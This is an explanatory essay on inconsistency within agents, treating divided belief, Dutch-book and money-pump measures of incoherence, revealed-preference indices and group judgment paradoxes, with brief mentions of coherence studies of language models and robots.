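# Inconsistency Among an Agent's Beliefs, Goals, Values and Actions, and Whether It Matters Morally

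## Kinds of inconsistency within an agent

Two or more of an agent's attitudes or actions are inconsistent when they cannot all be true, or when the agent cannot achieve them all or live up to them all. The agent may be a person, an organisation or an artificial system. People hold contradictory beliefs, pursue conflicting goals and act against values they profess, sometimes for years without much trouble. Theorists of rationality ask what, if anything, is wrong with this. Moral philosophers disagree over whether it is bad in itself, bad only because of its consequences, or often harmless.

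A family doctor believes that doctors prescribe a certain sleeping pill too often, and she values caution. She also wants to keep her consultations short because the waiting room is always full, and she ends many of them by prescribing the pill. She is inconsistent in some way, but that description could refer to several different faults.

So far her beliefs are consistent, since other doctors may be the ones who overprescribe. Her beliefs are inconsistent only if she also accepts that some of her own prescriptions last month were needless, yet judges each one justified when she considers it individually.

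Her goals also conflict. She wants to be careful and to keep to her schedule, but explaining to a patient how to come off a sleeping pill takes longer than printing a prescription. This conflict depends on her circumstances, and a nurse-run sleep clinic might end it. In *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation*, Logi Gunnarsson (2014) distinguishes such contingent conflicts from inherent ones, in which one course of action promotes certain values and the other undermines their promotion. His example comes from the film *Donnie Brasco*, in which an FBI agent infiltrates the Mafia and comes to like the criminal's life. Changing the agent's schedule would not resolve his conflict, because committing crimes undermines his goal of fighting crime.

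Perhaps, though, the doctor talks about caution at staff meetings but actually cares about a short queue. *Attachments and the moral psychology of internal conflicts* (Raffaele Rodogno, 2017) offers a way to tell. It describes an attachment as a persistent form of valuing that shows in a pattern of feelings, attention and motives. A person attached to her work is prone to shame when she does it badly, notices news that bears on it and treats that news as a reason to act. A doctor attached to caution would feel bad on learning that a patient had become dependent, and would read the new guideline when it came out. If she does neither, she probably only professes to value caution.

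If she does both and still writes the prescription, her action conflicts with a value she holds. If she also judges, while seeing this patient, that it would be best to refuse, and prescribes anyway, her fault is akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement of what it is best to do. She may also be inconsistent over time, resolving every January to stop renewing old prescriptions and renewing them again by March without any new evidence.

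The remedy depends on which of these descriptions is true. An audit would expose a conflict among her beliefs, and longer appointments would ease a conflict among her goals, but neither would help much if she only professes the value.

### Coherence and reasons

Structural rationality requires an agent's attitudes to fit together, whatever reasons the agent has for each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) contrasts it with substantive rationality, which is responding well to reasons. Someone who stakes her life savings on a horse race may have coherent attitudes and still be substantively irrational, because she has strong reasons not to make the bet.

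An observer can spot a structural fault without taking sides. Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will want him to give up the first belief and an anarcho-capitalist the second, but they can agree that he should not hold both. The observer also doesn't need to know much about the subject. Someone ignorant of pharmacology can see that the doctor's beliefs about last month's prescriptions conflict, but would have to read the case notes to say which of them she should drop.

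Three requirements are standard:

- **Belief:** do not believe both p and not-p.
- **Means and ends:** if you intend an end and believe that some step is necessary to it, intend that step.
- **Judgement and intention:** if you judge that you ought to do something, intend to do it.

Philosophers have proposed many more rules, such as a ban on circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). They also dispute how to read the "if" in these rules. Take the rule on judgement and intention. On the narrow-scope reading, if an agent believes she ought to do something, rationality requires her to intend to do it. On the wide-scope reading, rationality forbids having the belief without the intention, so she can also comply by dropping the belief.

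The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Ava, an imaginary environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow reading, B and B → R(I) together imply that rationality requires Ava to intend the extinction of humanity. On the wide reading, B and R(B → I) imply this only if one adds the principle that whenever p is true and rationality requires "if p then q", it requires q. Many philosophers reject that principle. Defenders of the narrow reading reply that Ava's two ways of complying, forming the intention and dropping the belief, are not equally good. Forming an intention because one judges an act right is ordinary good reasoning, whereas dropping the judgement merely because one lacks the intention looks like cheating. Several wide-scope theorists answer that this asymmetry comes from separate rules about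 which attitudes a person may base on which others. On their view, coherence requires only that Ava do one or the other, and which she should do depends on her reasons.

Some philosophers think reasons also explain the demand for coherence. On their account, attitudes are incoherent when, whatever the situation, at least one of them must lack the support of reasons. Believing both p and not-p is incoherent, for example, because no body of evidence supports both. Optional ends are a problem for this account. Suppose a woman may either go to the supermarket or not, and knows that to go she must get on her bike now. Her reasons permit her to intend the trip, and they also permit her not to intend to get on the bike. Yet if she intends the trip and does not intend to get on the bike, her attitudes are incoherent. Defenders reply that she still goes against a reason of economy, since people who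 keep intentions they will not carry out tend to waste resources. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue in *Which Reasons?* that structural rationality is not the same as responsiveness to reasons of any kind.

Even the demand for consistent beliefs may have exceptions. An author who believes every claim in her book may still write in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. Her beliefs cannot all be true, and she knows it, but she is arguably being reasonable. The doctor who stands by each of last month's prescriptions but grants that some were needless is in much the same position, so her inconsistency does not by itself show that she is being unreasonable.

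### Divided belief

The preface writer has all her beliefs in view, but other inconsistencies survive because the person never considers the beliefs together. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his life in Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the street and the railway would have to differ in direction by at least 50 degrees if the first two beliefs were true. The three beliefs therefore could not all be true.

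In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, yet Lewis did not believe everything. Some logicians would have explained this by weakening the rules of inference. Lewis proposed instead that his beliefs lay in overlapping bodies that became active in different situations. The belief about the street belonged to one body, the belief about the railway to another, and the belief that they were parallel to both. No single body contained all three, and he avoided inferring everything by not combining the bodies when he reasoned. Once they were no longer separate, his beliefs changed immediately, and he came to think that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest.

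An agent has divided beliefs when it stores information in separate sets, each of which guides some of its actions but not others. Lewis called this fragmentation, and philosophers of mind still do, but "divided belief" is a less confusing name.

Andy Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, adds behaviour to the example. Asked which way is north, Lewis points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the track when he is on the train. To walk from one to the other, he always sets off at a right angle. It is hard to say how a person would behave if he steered by a single map of Princeton with a contradiction in it, but Lewis behaves sensibly in two different ways, each of which fits a possible Princeton. Egan therefore compares belief to an atlas, an image he takes from the philosopher Seth Yalcin. A full description of a believer must list the maps and state which behaviour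 each one guides, and when. Times and places alone are not enough, because a person can use two maps at once. Egan imagines a chess player who plays expertly while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games.

The atlas also covers cases without contradiction. Lucille, another of Egan's characters, cannot come up with the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether it was Gretl, she immediately says yes. When a power cut turned off the television, a friend of Egan's went upstairs to check email on the computer, despite knowing perfectly well that computers need electricity. The friend could use that knowledge to answer questions but not to decide what to do next. Divided belief and inconsistency can therefore each occur without the other, since the author's inconsistency in her preface need not involve divided belief.

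The doctor's inconsistency may be of this kind. When she reads a journal, her belief about the pill guides what she thinks and says. Late in a ten-minute appointment, it may play no part. If so, she is not defying her judgement when she prescribes the pill. A reminder would help to distinguish the cases. If a warning appears on her screen and she stops, embarrassed, and cancels the prescription, she probably had the belief but failed to use it. If she sighs and clicks through, it is more likely that she is akratic or never really held the value.

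This kind of explanation is too easy if a theorist may add a new map for every occasion. Some atlas will then fit any behaviour, and it will merely redescribe what the agent did. Egan regards how to limit the number of maps as an open and urgent question. Anyone who hopes to count the divisions within a mind has to answer it.

### What fragmentation is not

Fragmentation, in the wider sense that covers more than beliefs, is lasting inconsistency among an agent's beliefs, goals, values and actions. A single lapse or a change of mind doesn't count. Fragmentation is easy to confuse with several other conditions.

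A person can have inconsistent attitudes without feeling torn. Rodogno imagines someone whose friend shows her that her beliefs are inconsistent. She may be confused for a while or may not care, but in either case she knowingly holds inconsistent beliefs without being conflicted. To be conflicted, she has to care about the beliefs, as does a woman of faith and science who finds that her belief in free will is incompatible with her deterministic picture of the universe and cannot bring herself to give up either. People can also be conflicted without feeling torn. Rodogno describes an academic who is falling behind at work, snaps at the children, resents a spouse and feels ashamed afterwards, but never connects any of this with the competing demands of job and family. How a person feels is therefore weak evidence about whether her attitudes are consistent.

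Rodogno uses "ambivalence" for mixed feelings or contradictory ideas about the same thing. Gunnarsson uses it more strictly, for someone to whom two inherently conflicting courses of action are both of fundamental importance, and who can neither settle on one nor judge them equally good. Unlike the akratic doctor, who acts against a judgment already made, this person has not reached a judgment. Ambivalence can turn into fragmentation if the person keeps acting on both sides of the conflict. Gunnarsson imagines Brasco as a policeman in Berlin on workdays and a criminal in New York at weekends. While leading both lives, Brasco might stop asking which is better overall, or he might keep asking without finding an answer. The distance between the cities keeps his individual actions from defeating one another, but one life can still undermine the values that the other promotes.

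A doctor who prescribed the pill freely for ten years but stopped after reading a new trial has merely changed her mind, even though her earlier beliefs contradict her present ones. Philosophers disagree about how far rationality constrains a person's attitudes over time. One fairly modest proposal is that people should not abandon beliefs or intentions arbitrarily, which would count against letting resolutions lapse every March. People also cannot adjust all their attitudes the moment they learn something, so few would criticise the doctor for taking a few weeks to change her habits after reading the trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reason to doubt that any principled rule could fix how long a delay is too long, since the answer seems to vary with the person and the circumstances. The word "lasting" in the definition of fragmentation is vague in the same way.

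From outside, division of labour looks most like fragmentation, because here too different parts of an agent use different information. When Egan drives around Baltimore, he does not need his beliefs about the streets of New Brunswick. Because his attention is limited, he does well to leave them idle, and he argues elsewhere that dividing beliefs can even limit the damage that unreliable ones do. But street plans of Baltimore and New Brunswick do not contradict each other, whereas Lewis's two maps of Princeton do. Goals and organisations can be checked in the same way. A sales department and a safety department may have different aims without inconsistency, provided that the firm can achieve both.

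### Two harms and three questions

If the doctor's inconsistency is real and has lasted for years, one reason to mind it is agency harm, a loss of an agent's power to form ends and carry them out. Her hurry undermines her caution, her bouts of caution make her late, and she ends up less careful and less prompt than she could have been. Rodogno describes a more severe form, in which conflict among the things a person cares about causes such stress, anxiety or depression that she can no longer pursue them. Some theories of rationality make related claims. Christine Korsgaard holds that people need coherence to be agents at all, and Michael Bratman that they need it to govern themselves. Critics ask whether agency or self-government always requires coherence, and whether everyone always has reason to want them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet shown that an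 answer of this type escapes both objections.

The other reason is stability harm, an increased risk that an agent, or something that depends on it, will break down or change abruptly under strain. The doctor may get nearly everything she wants for years because nothing forces her to compare her beliefs with her prescriptions. If an inspector then asks for the figures, she may stop prescribing the pill within a week, and patients who have taken it every night for a decade will have to manage without it.

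Three questions remain. Can anyone measure fragmentation in a person, a company or a machine well enough to say that one agent is more fragmented than another? Is fragmentation bad only because of agency harm and stability harm, or does it also matter in itself that a person should be an integrated self, whose projects, values, emotions and desires fit together? Would removing fragmentation make an agent safe? The doctor's case gives some reason to doubt this. She could remove every inconsistency by deciding that the pill is harmless, no longer valuing caution, and prescribing the pill more than before.

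## Measuring inconsistency in a single agent

Researchers can measure an inconsistency most exactly when someone else could make money from it. If a person puts numbers on her beliefs, or leaves a record of what she bought and at what prices, researchers can calculate how much she would lose to someone who exploited the inconsistency. Goals and professed values have no prices, so psychologists use ratings and experiments instead.

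### Beliefs

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. She would then consider 0.6 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. If she buys both for 1.2, exactly one of them pays, so she loses 0.2 whether or not it rains.

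*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti to connect such losses with incoherence. An agent's probabilities for a finite set of events are open to a Dutch book if and only if they cannot be extended to a full assignment that obeys the laws of probability. An observer can check this from the agent's answers alone, without waiting to see which events occur.

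The theorem only distinguishes coherent agents from incoherent ones. The size of the guaranteed loss can't by itself measure how incoherent an agent is, because it doubles if the tickets pay 2 instead of 1, although her beliefs are the same. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets, and define the rate of incoherence as the highest ratio that an opponent could secure. An opponent does best against the rain agent by selling her the two tickets in equal numbers. If he sold her more than one and a half times as many of one kind as of the other, she would make money when that kind paid out.

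The rate depends on how one measures the size of a bet. Another approach measures how far her two probabilities are from the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, without using bets.

| Scale | Calculation for the rain agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss divided by total stakes | 0.2 / 2 | 0.1 |
| Loss divided by the largest stake | 0.2 / 1 | 0.2 |
| Loss divided by the sum she paid | 0.2 / 1.2 | 1/6, about 0.17 |
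| Loss divided by what the seller put at risk | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Distance to the nearest coherent pair | √(0.1² + 0.1²) | about 0.14 |

All five results describe the same beliefs, so a figure for incoherence means little without its scale. The choice of scale can also change which of two agents comes out worse. Suppose one person pays 1.01 for a note that is certain to pay 1, and another pays 5 for it. Dividing each person's certain loss by the most they could lose gives both a rate of 1, because the two amounts are equal. Dividing the loss by the stake gives 0.01 and 4, which fits the intuition that the second person has made a much bigger mistake. But the stake is harder to interpret. The most a bettor could lose is the deposit she would need to cover her bets, whereas Schervish and colleagues had found no such practical meaning for the stake.

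They also show that a rate of incoherence reflects only the agent's worst set of bets. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and an agent gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7. If she buys one-unit tickets on the last two, she pays 1.5 and gets back at most 1. She loses at least 0.5 on total stakes of 2, a rate of 0.25. Adding a ticket on the first event raises her certain loss to 0.6, but it also raises the stakes to 3, so the rate falls to 0.2. An opponent seeking the highest rate would therefore leave that ticket out.

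This is awkward for anyone who wants to know how inconsistent a person is overall. Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 both to rain and to no rain, and also both to her football team winning and to its not winning. Her rate by total stakes is 0.1, the same as that of someone who makes only the mistake about rain. The distance measure separates them, because the second mistake raises the distance from 0.14 to 0.2. But this kind of distance can grow with every belief added, so a fair comparison requires asking both people the same questions.

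The philosopher Julia Staffel has examined what reducing incoherence is good for. According to Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, her book *Unsettled Thoughts* shows that any incoherent set of probabilities can be shifted towards coherence in some way that is certain to make them more accurate and less exposed to Dutch books. The rain agent can do this by moving to 0.5 and 0.5. If one scores each probability by the square of its distance from the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what does not), her total error falls from 0.52 to 0.5 whether or not it rains. But greater coherence does not always bring greater accuracy. Moving to 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain would also make her coherent, but on a dry day it would raise her error to 1.62. Konek argues that even the claim that some shift is certain to help needs a small adjustment.

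Measures of incoherence based on betting losses and those based on distance can agree about changes over time. The standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence is undefined for an agent who starts out incoherent. Staffel (2021), in *Updating incoherent credences*, proposes that such an agent should at least avoid plans for revision that increase her possible sure loss. This is equivalent to avoiding plans that increase her incoherence on a distance measure.

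Common statistical practice can also produce small rates of incoherence. Many statisticians test hypotheses at a fixed 5 percent level, however noisy their measurements are. Schervish and colleagues consider a statistician who does this once with measurements whose standard deviation is 1 and once with a standard deviation of 2. She acts as though the hypothesis had a prior probability of about 0.76 in the first case and about 0.67 in the second. An opponent could extract a rate of incoherence of at most about 0.083 from the two tests, half that of the rain agent on the same scale.

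### Choices

In a money pump, an agent accepts each of a series of trades that together leave her with what she had at the start but less money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap B for A, then a little to swap A for C, and then a little to swap C for B.

Economists look for the same pattern in shopping records. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids these choices from forming a loop. If a chain of choices ranks bundle x at least as high as bundle y, she must never have bought y when x would have cost less. Afriat's theorem states that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if a single stable utility function could explain them all.

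Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears. In the first week, apples cost 2 each and pears cost 1, and she buys four apples and one pear for 9. One apple and four pears would have cost 6. In the second week, apples cost 1 each and pears cost 2, and she buys one apple and four pears for 9. Four apples and one pear would have cost 6. Each week she chose one bundle when she could have afforded the other, so each counts as better than the other.

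Afriat's efficiency index measures how far her budgets would have to shrink to remove the loop. Shrinking both by a third leaves her 6 a week, which is no longer more than enough for the other bundle, so the index is 2/3, compared with 1 for a consistent shopper. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced the money pump index, which measures the share of her spending that a trader could take from her. In the first week he buys one apple and four pears for 6 and sells her four apples and one pear for 9. In the second week he swaps the bundles, again buying for 6 and selling for 9. He ends up with no fruit and a profit of 6 out of the 18 she spent, so the index is 1/3, compared with 0 for a consistent shopper.

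By either calculation, the shopper wastes a third of her money, but only because her two mistakes are equally large. Suppose apples had cost 1.7 and pears 1.8 in the second week. She would have paid 8.9 for her bundle when the other cost 8.6. Afriat's index rises to about 0.97, because a tiny cut in her budget is enough to break the loop in the second week. The money pump index falls only to about 0.18, because the trader still makes 3 in the first week. Echenique and colleagues construct a sequence of three purchases in which Afriat's index is a perfect 1 while the money pump index comes as close to 1 as one likes. That shopper is more consistent than the apple buyer by Afriat's index but less consistent by the money pump index.

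Both indices are defensible. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) interprets Afriat's index as a measure of wasted spending. On this reading, a score of 0.95 means roughly that some utility function explains the purchases if the shopper may waste up to 5 percent of each budget. The paper also acknowledges that the index is only one way to combine the waste from different purchases into a score. Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when the purchases violate GARP, if a comparison falls exactly on the edge of a budget. Drawing prices at random almost certainly avoids this. The money pump index is positive whenever purchases violate GARP, but it can jump when the chosen bundles change very slightly.

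The money pump index is also hard to compute. A record of 26 purchases could contain about 4 × 10²⁵ different loops. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on the original paper of the same title, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) show that computing the average or median over all violations is impractical for large data sets. They propose using the largest and smallest pumps instead, which a computer can find efficiently.

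Some money pumps need not be a sign of irrationality. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives the example of a consumer who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. A trader who took the other side would lose 2 in the first period and make 4 in the second. But the goods may be festive ones, which people want more of during the festival even though prices are higher. GARP allows these purchases because it rules out only pumps in which the trader makes money at every step. Counting every money pump as inconsistency would require assuming that people's wants do not vary with the season.

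### Goals and conduct

Psychologists can measure conflict among goals with a grid. A person lists the things she is typically trying to do, writes the same list along the top and down the side, and rates how strongly success in each would help or hinder each of the others. The family doctor might fill in the grid as follows, using a scale from −2 (a serious hindrance) to +2 (a great help).

| Effect of success in… | on careful prescribing | on keeping to schedule | on being home for supper |
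|---|---|---|---|
| careful prescribing | – | −2 | −1 |
| keeping to schedule | −1 | – | +2 |
| being home for supper | −1 | +1 | – |

The grid need not be symmetrical. Careful prescribing seriously hinders her punctuality, whereas keeping to schedule makes her only somewhat less careful. The result also depends on how one adds up the cells. Her total is −2, the same as that of a colleague who reports one serious hindrance and no other effects. If one counts only the hindrances, she has five points and he has two. In her total, the support between punctuality and supper offsets most of the conflict.

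A grid of pairs can also miss conflicts that involve three or more goals. Someone with four free hours in the evening may want to spend two hours each on exercising, practising the piano and helping her son with his homework. She can do any two, so she may report no conflict between any pair, but she can't do all three. A hindrance rating also doesn't show whether the conflict is what Gunnarsson calls contingent or inherent. The doctor might give careful prescribing the same −2 whether she needed longer appointments or caution and speed were incompatible in principle.

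Another common measure compares what people intend with what they do, and psychologists call the shortfall the intention–behaviour gap. A simple correlation between the two is a poor measure of how much intentions influence behaviour, because people often intend to keep doing what they already do. A runner who intends to run next week, and then runs, may be acting on habit. Experiments that change the intentions of a randomly chosen group, and then check whether the group's behaviour changes too, are more informative.

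Suppose a talk on exercise raises listeners' average intention to exercise by 0.6 standard deviations relative to a control group, and raises the amount they exercise by 0.3 standard deviations. The effect on behaviour is half the size of the effect on intention, but this does not mean that half of the listeners were akratic. Some may have forgotten, fallen ill or changed their minds beforehand, and others may have fully carried out a weak intention. The talk may also have affected behaviour directly, perhaps because the speaker handed out gym passes. To find akrasia, a researcher would have to ask people what they thought best at the moment they acted otherwise.

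### Separating values, actions and noise

To measure the gap between an agent's values and actions, a researcher has to identify the values without relying on the actions. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) says that cost-based measures such as Afriat's have the advantage of using only observable choices, with no assumptions about unobservable preferences. Because they use only choices, these measures can't detect hypocrisy. A doctor who always praises caution at staff meetings, but always prescribes the sleeping pill within two minutes, can make perfectly consistent choices. If a researcher infers from her prescriptions that she values speed, her actions will appear to match her values.

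The opposite mistake is to accept whatever values she professes. Rodogno's signs of attachment, such as shame and attention to relevant news, are better evidence of what she values. A researcher would have to collect this evidence before looking at the prescriptions, and not revise the result afterwards. If the researcher reclassified a value as lip service whenever a person failed to act on it, then by definition no one could act against her values.

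Andrews describes a study that could detect a mismatch between beliefs and decisions because it did not infer the beliefs from the decisions. The researchers asked large language models (AI systems trained on text) for the probabilities of various outcomes, then examined whether these answers accounted for the models' decisions. The stated probabilities did not fully account for them.

Random variation can look like conflict. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a simulated robot that has two equally good routes to its goal. It recalculates its route at every step, and rounding errors can make either route seem slightly better, so its planned first move keeps switching between right and up even though it has only one goal. Making it stick to a route for a few steps would stop the switching, but the same remedy would only settle a real conflict in favour of one side for a while.

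People's choices can vary at random too, but they can also vary with the occasion. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* considers Bob, who thinks of himself both as a vegan and as a good family member. It is more plausible that his veganism governs his daily shopping and the conflict becomes acute when his family serves him chicken at Christmas than that he draws a preference at random each time he acts. If Bob eats meat at one meal in a hundred, a record of where and with whom he ate could distinguish these models, but a count of his meals could not. Researchers can test which model is right by repeating a choice in the same circumstances and then changing one circumstance at a time. Studies of AI systems separate random from systematic mistakes by calculating error-incoherence, the share of a system's error that comes from variation between attempts.

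Shopping records contain many violations of GARP, but these may be only noise. Echenique and colleagues examined two years of food purchases by 494 American households and found that 396 violated GARP at least once. The typical money pump index was about 6 percent of spending, or $12.80 a month. Their data contained shelf prices, which can differ from what people paid, so they tested whether price errors could explain the violations and could not reject that explanation. However, their test tends to miss real violations, which weakens the result as evidence of consistency.

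A yes-or-no test of consistency is too strict to distinguish between most people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment on choices under uncertainty in which only 20 subjects, or 13 percent, had no violations. Scores for the degree of consistency are more informative, but they too must be compared with what random choices would produce. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, using two years of their meat and vegetable purchases and an experiment in which they divided tokens between two risky accounts. Afriat's index, a consistency score, averaged 0.946 for the supermarket purchases and 0.941 in the experiment.

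The average scores were similar in the two settings, but the results differed greatly when the researchers compared each person's choices with random ones. They shuffled each person's spending shares among her budgets thousands of times and checked whether her real choices were more consistent than at least 95 percent of the shuffled ones. In the experiment 77 percent of people passed this test, but in the supermarket only 23 percent did. A score of about 0.95 is therefore good evidence of stable preferences in the experiment but poor evidence in the supermarket. For most of the shoppers, it would be rash to attribute either the consistency or the lapses to their preferences.

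Trying to remove irrelevant variation can also remove the inconsistency one wants to measure. Andrews recommends giving a language model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers should be consistent across roles. This is sensible for testing a single forecaster. But if Lewis had answered one batch of questions on Nassau Street and another on the train, each batch could have been coherent on its own. Divided belief shows up only if one pools answers from different situations, so a study of fragmentation has to vary the role or situation.

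### Measures that assume harm

Some definitions make harm a requirement, so they can't show whether inconsistency is harmful. Howard defines neurosis in a machine as behaviour that an observer in touch with reality would judge counterproductive or inefficient, even though it may follow a coherent internal logic. By this definition, all neurosis hinders the machine's mission. But the definition covers a consistent robot that always takes a long detour because of an exaggerated fear, and leaves out an inconsistent one that does its job well. It may be useful for repairing robots, but testing whether inconsistency damages an agent's work requires a definition that doesn't select cases by the damage.

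The same problem arises when a questionnaire about inner conflict asks people whether they feel overwhelmed or have trouble getting through the day. High scores will correlate with distress partly because the questions are about distress. To test for agency harm, a researcher should first measure the mismatch among someone's goals, then separately count how many she later achieves. To test for stability harm, the researcher should leave breakdowns out of the measure of inconsistency. Similarly, a finding that people with low consistency scores are poorer or less healthy would mean little if the scores already counted failures to earn money or stay healthy.

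The sure losses in Dutch books and money pumps are hypothetical, so they do not make harm part of the definition of inconsistency. The rain agent loses 0.2 only if someone sells her both tickets, and Echenique and colleagues treat their trader as fictional. A household with a money pump index of 6 percent has not necessarily lost 6 percent of its food budget to anyone. Whether exposure to a loss that never happens gives people a reason to be coherent is a further philosophical question.

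### Whether one index could combine them

An agent can pass separate tests of her beliefs and her preferences and still fail to combine the two consistently. Andrews therefore recommends a joint test, by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, that checks whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can explain a series of bets. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if it rains and another pays 1 if it stays dry. When rain tickets cost 2 and dry tickets cost 1, an agent buys three rain tickets and two dry ones. When both cost 1, she has more to spend and buys four rain tickets and six dry ones.

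These purchases satisfy GARP, since she could not have afforded the second bundle the first time. But no fixed probability of rain explains them, assuming that an extra unit of money is never worth more to her when she is richer. Buying more rain tickets when they cost twice as much as dry ones makes sense only if she thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, while buying more dry tickets at equal prices makes sense only if she thinks dry weather is at least as likely as rain. Andrews proposes a score for such cases, based on how far one must discount the larger payouts before the contradiction disappears. Here the larger payout is one and a half times the smaller each time, so one must discount it by a third, and her score is 1/3.

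The joint test can combine beliefs and preferences because money provides a common unit. It also depends on a particular theory of rational choice. The standard version counts someone as inconsistent if she prefers known risks to unknown ones, though many people regard that preference as reasonable. Andrews notes that other tests allow for it. The joint test applies only to choices with monetary payoffs, so it can't measure the doctor's broken resolution or the tension between her caution and her schedule.

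Including these would require choosing weights, and the choice could decide the outcome. Imagine the doctor scores 0.1 for incoherent beliefs and 0.3 for conflicting goals, and her colleague scores 0.2 and 0.15. With equal weights, she averages 0.2 and he averages 0.175, so she seems more fragmented. Suppose the belief scores are rates of incoherence calculated by dividing by the total stakes, and come from simple cases like the rain agent's. Dividing by the largest stake instead would double them. The averages would become 0.25 and 0.275, and he would seem more fragmented, although neither person had changed.

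Weighting inconsistencies by money would leave out most goals and values. Weighting them by how much each conflict matters to the agent respects her point of view, but a person whose values conflict may give different weights on different days. Weighting each inconsistency by its likely harm would bring back the circularity, since a high score would then indicate harm by definition.

A combined index would be easier to defend if the different scores tended to go together, as they would if they all reflected a general trait of consistency. Chen and colleagues give reason to doubt this even for choices alone. Within each setting, four different indices ranked the same people similarly, with an average correlation of about 0.81. But scores in the experiment had almost no correlation with scores in the supermarket, whichever index they used. Noise in the supermarket data probably explains some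 of this, but a person's score in one setting is still a poor predictor of her score in the other. In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, correlations between scores for choices about risk, sharing money and buying food ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. The researchers suggest that consistency may consist of several separate skills.

Their results also make it hard to infer fragmentation, which by definition lasts, from a single score. In a separate group of 938 shoppers, scores from one two-year period correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 with scores from another. Stronger assumptions about people's preferences raised these correlations, so the underlying consistency may be more stable than the raw scores. Even so, a researcher would need to measure the same inconsistency more than once before calling someone fragmented.

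Keeping a separate score for each kind of inconsistency is safer. One agent is then more fragmented than another if, on the same questions and over the same period, she is at least as inconsistent in every respect and more inconsistent in at least one. This rule leaves many pairs of agents unranked, including the doctor and her colleague. Anyone arguing that fragmentation is harmful would have to specify which kind they mean.

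## Inconsistency in institutions

Suppose the family doctor thinks that her practice prescribes too many sleeping pills, while her colleague there thinks that it prescribes about the right number. Their beliefs conflict, but this alone does not make the practice inconsistent. The practice would be inconsistent if it told the health authority that it was cutting its prescriptions while instructing its receptionists to renew them as before.

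That description treats the practice as an agent. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents. On their account, an agent represents the world in some way, has goals, and can act on those goals in light of its representations. Pettit gives the example of a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. The robot has to register each bottle's size, shape, distance and direction, and adjust its movements to match. A company can meet these conditions if it tracks its sales, adopts a target and cuts its prices when sales fall short. A supermarket queue does not meet them, because no procedure combines the beliefs and goals of the people in it into shared ones that the queue acts on.

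On this view, a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members and how they organise themselves. The members need not get on well. The offices of the Nazi state were bitter rivals and the state still acted, though Plato remarked that even a band of thieves needs some fairness among its members.

Disagreement among members makes a group inconsistent only when it affects what the group decides, announces or does. A committee that votes six to five to build a bridge has members who disagree, but it has made one decision. If it votes the next month never to buy the land the bridge needs, the committee is inconsistent, even if no member has changed her mind.

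### A court with conflicting majorities

A group can be inconsistent even when every member is consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) uses a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
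|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, but if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. The defendant wins if the court counts only the votes on liability, but loses if it counts only the votes on the other two questions and infers liability from them. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox, and List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

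The votes can take place months apart. In List and Pettit's example of a political party, a majority promises in January to cut taxes and another majority promises in June to spend more on defence. In September the party has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose everyone agrees that the party can keep both promises only by making those cuts. If its members divide as the judges did, a majority will vote against the cuts, and the party will have a programme it cannot carry out.

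List and Pettit prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns any group of two or more people who must judge at least two independent propositions, the conjunction of the two, and the denial of that conjunction. They set three conditions on the procedure for combining the members' judgments:

- Universal domain: the procedure accepts any combination of individual judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
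- Anonymity: the result does not depend on who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure that meets all three can guarantee rational collective judgments, meaning judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. For each proposition it considers, a complete group accepts either the proposition or its negation, and a consistent group never accepts both. A deductively closed group accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted.

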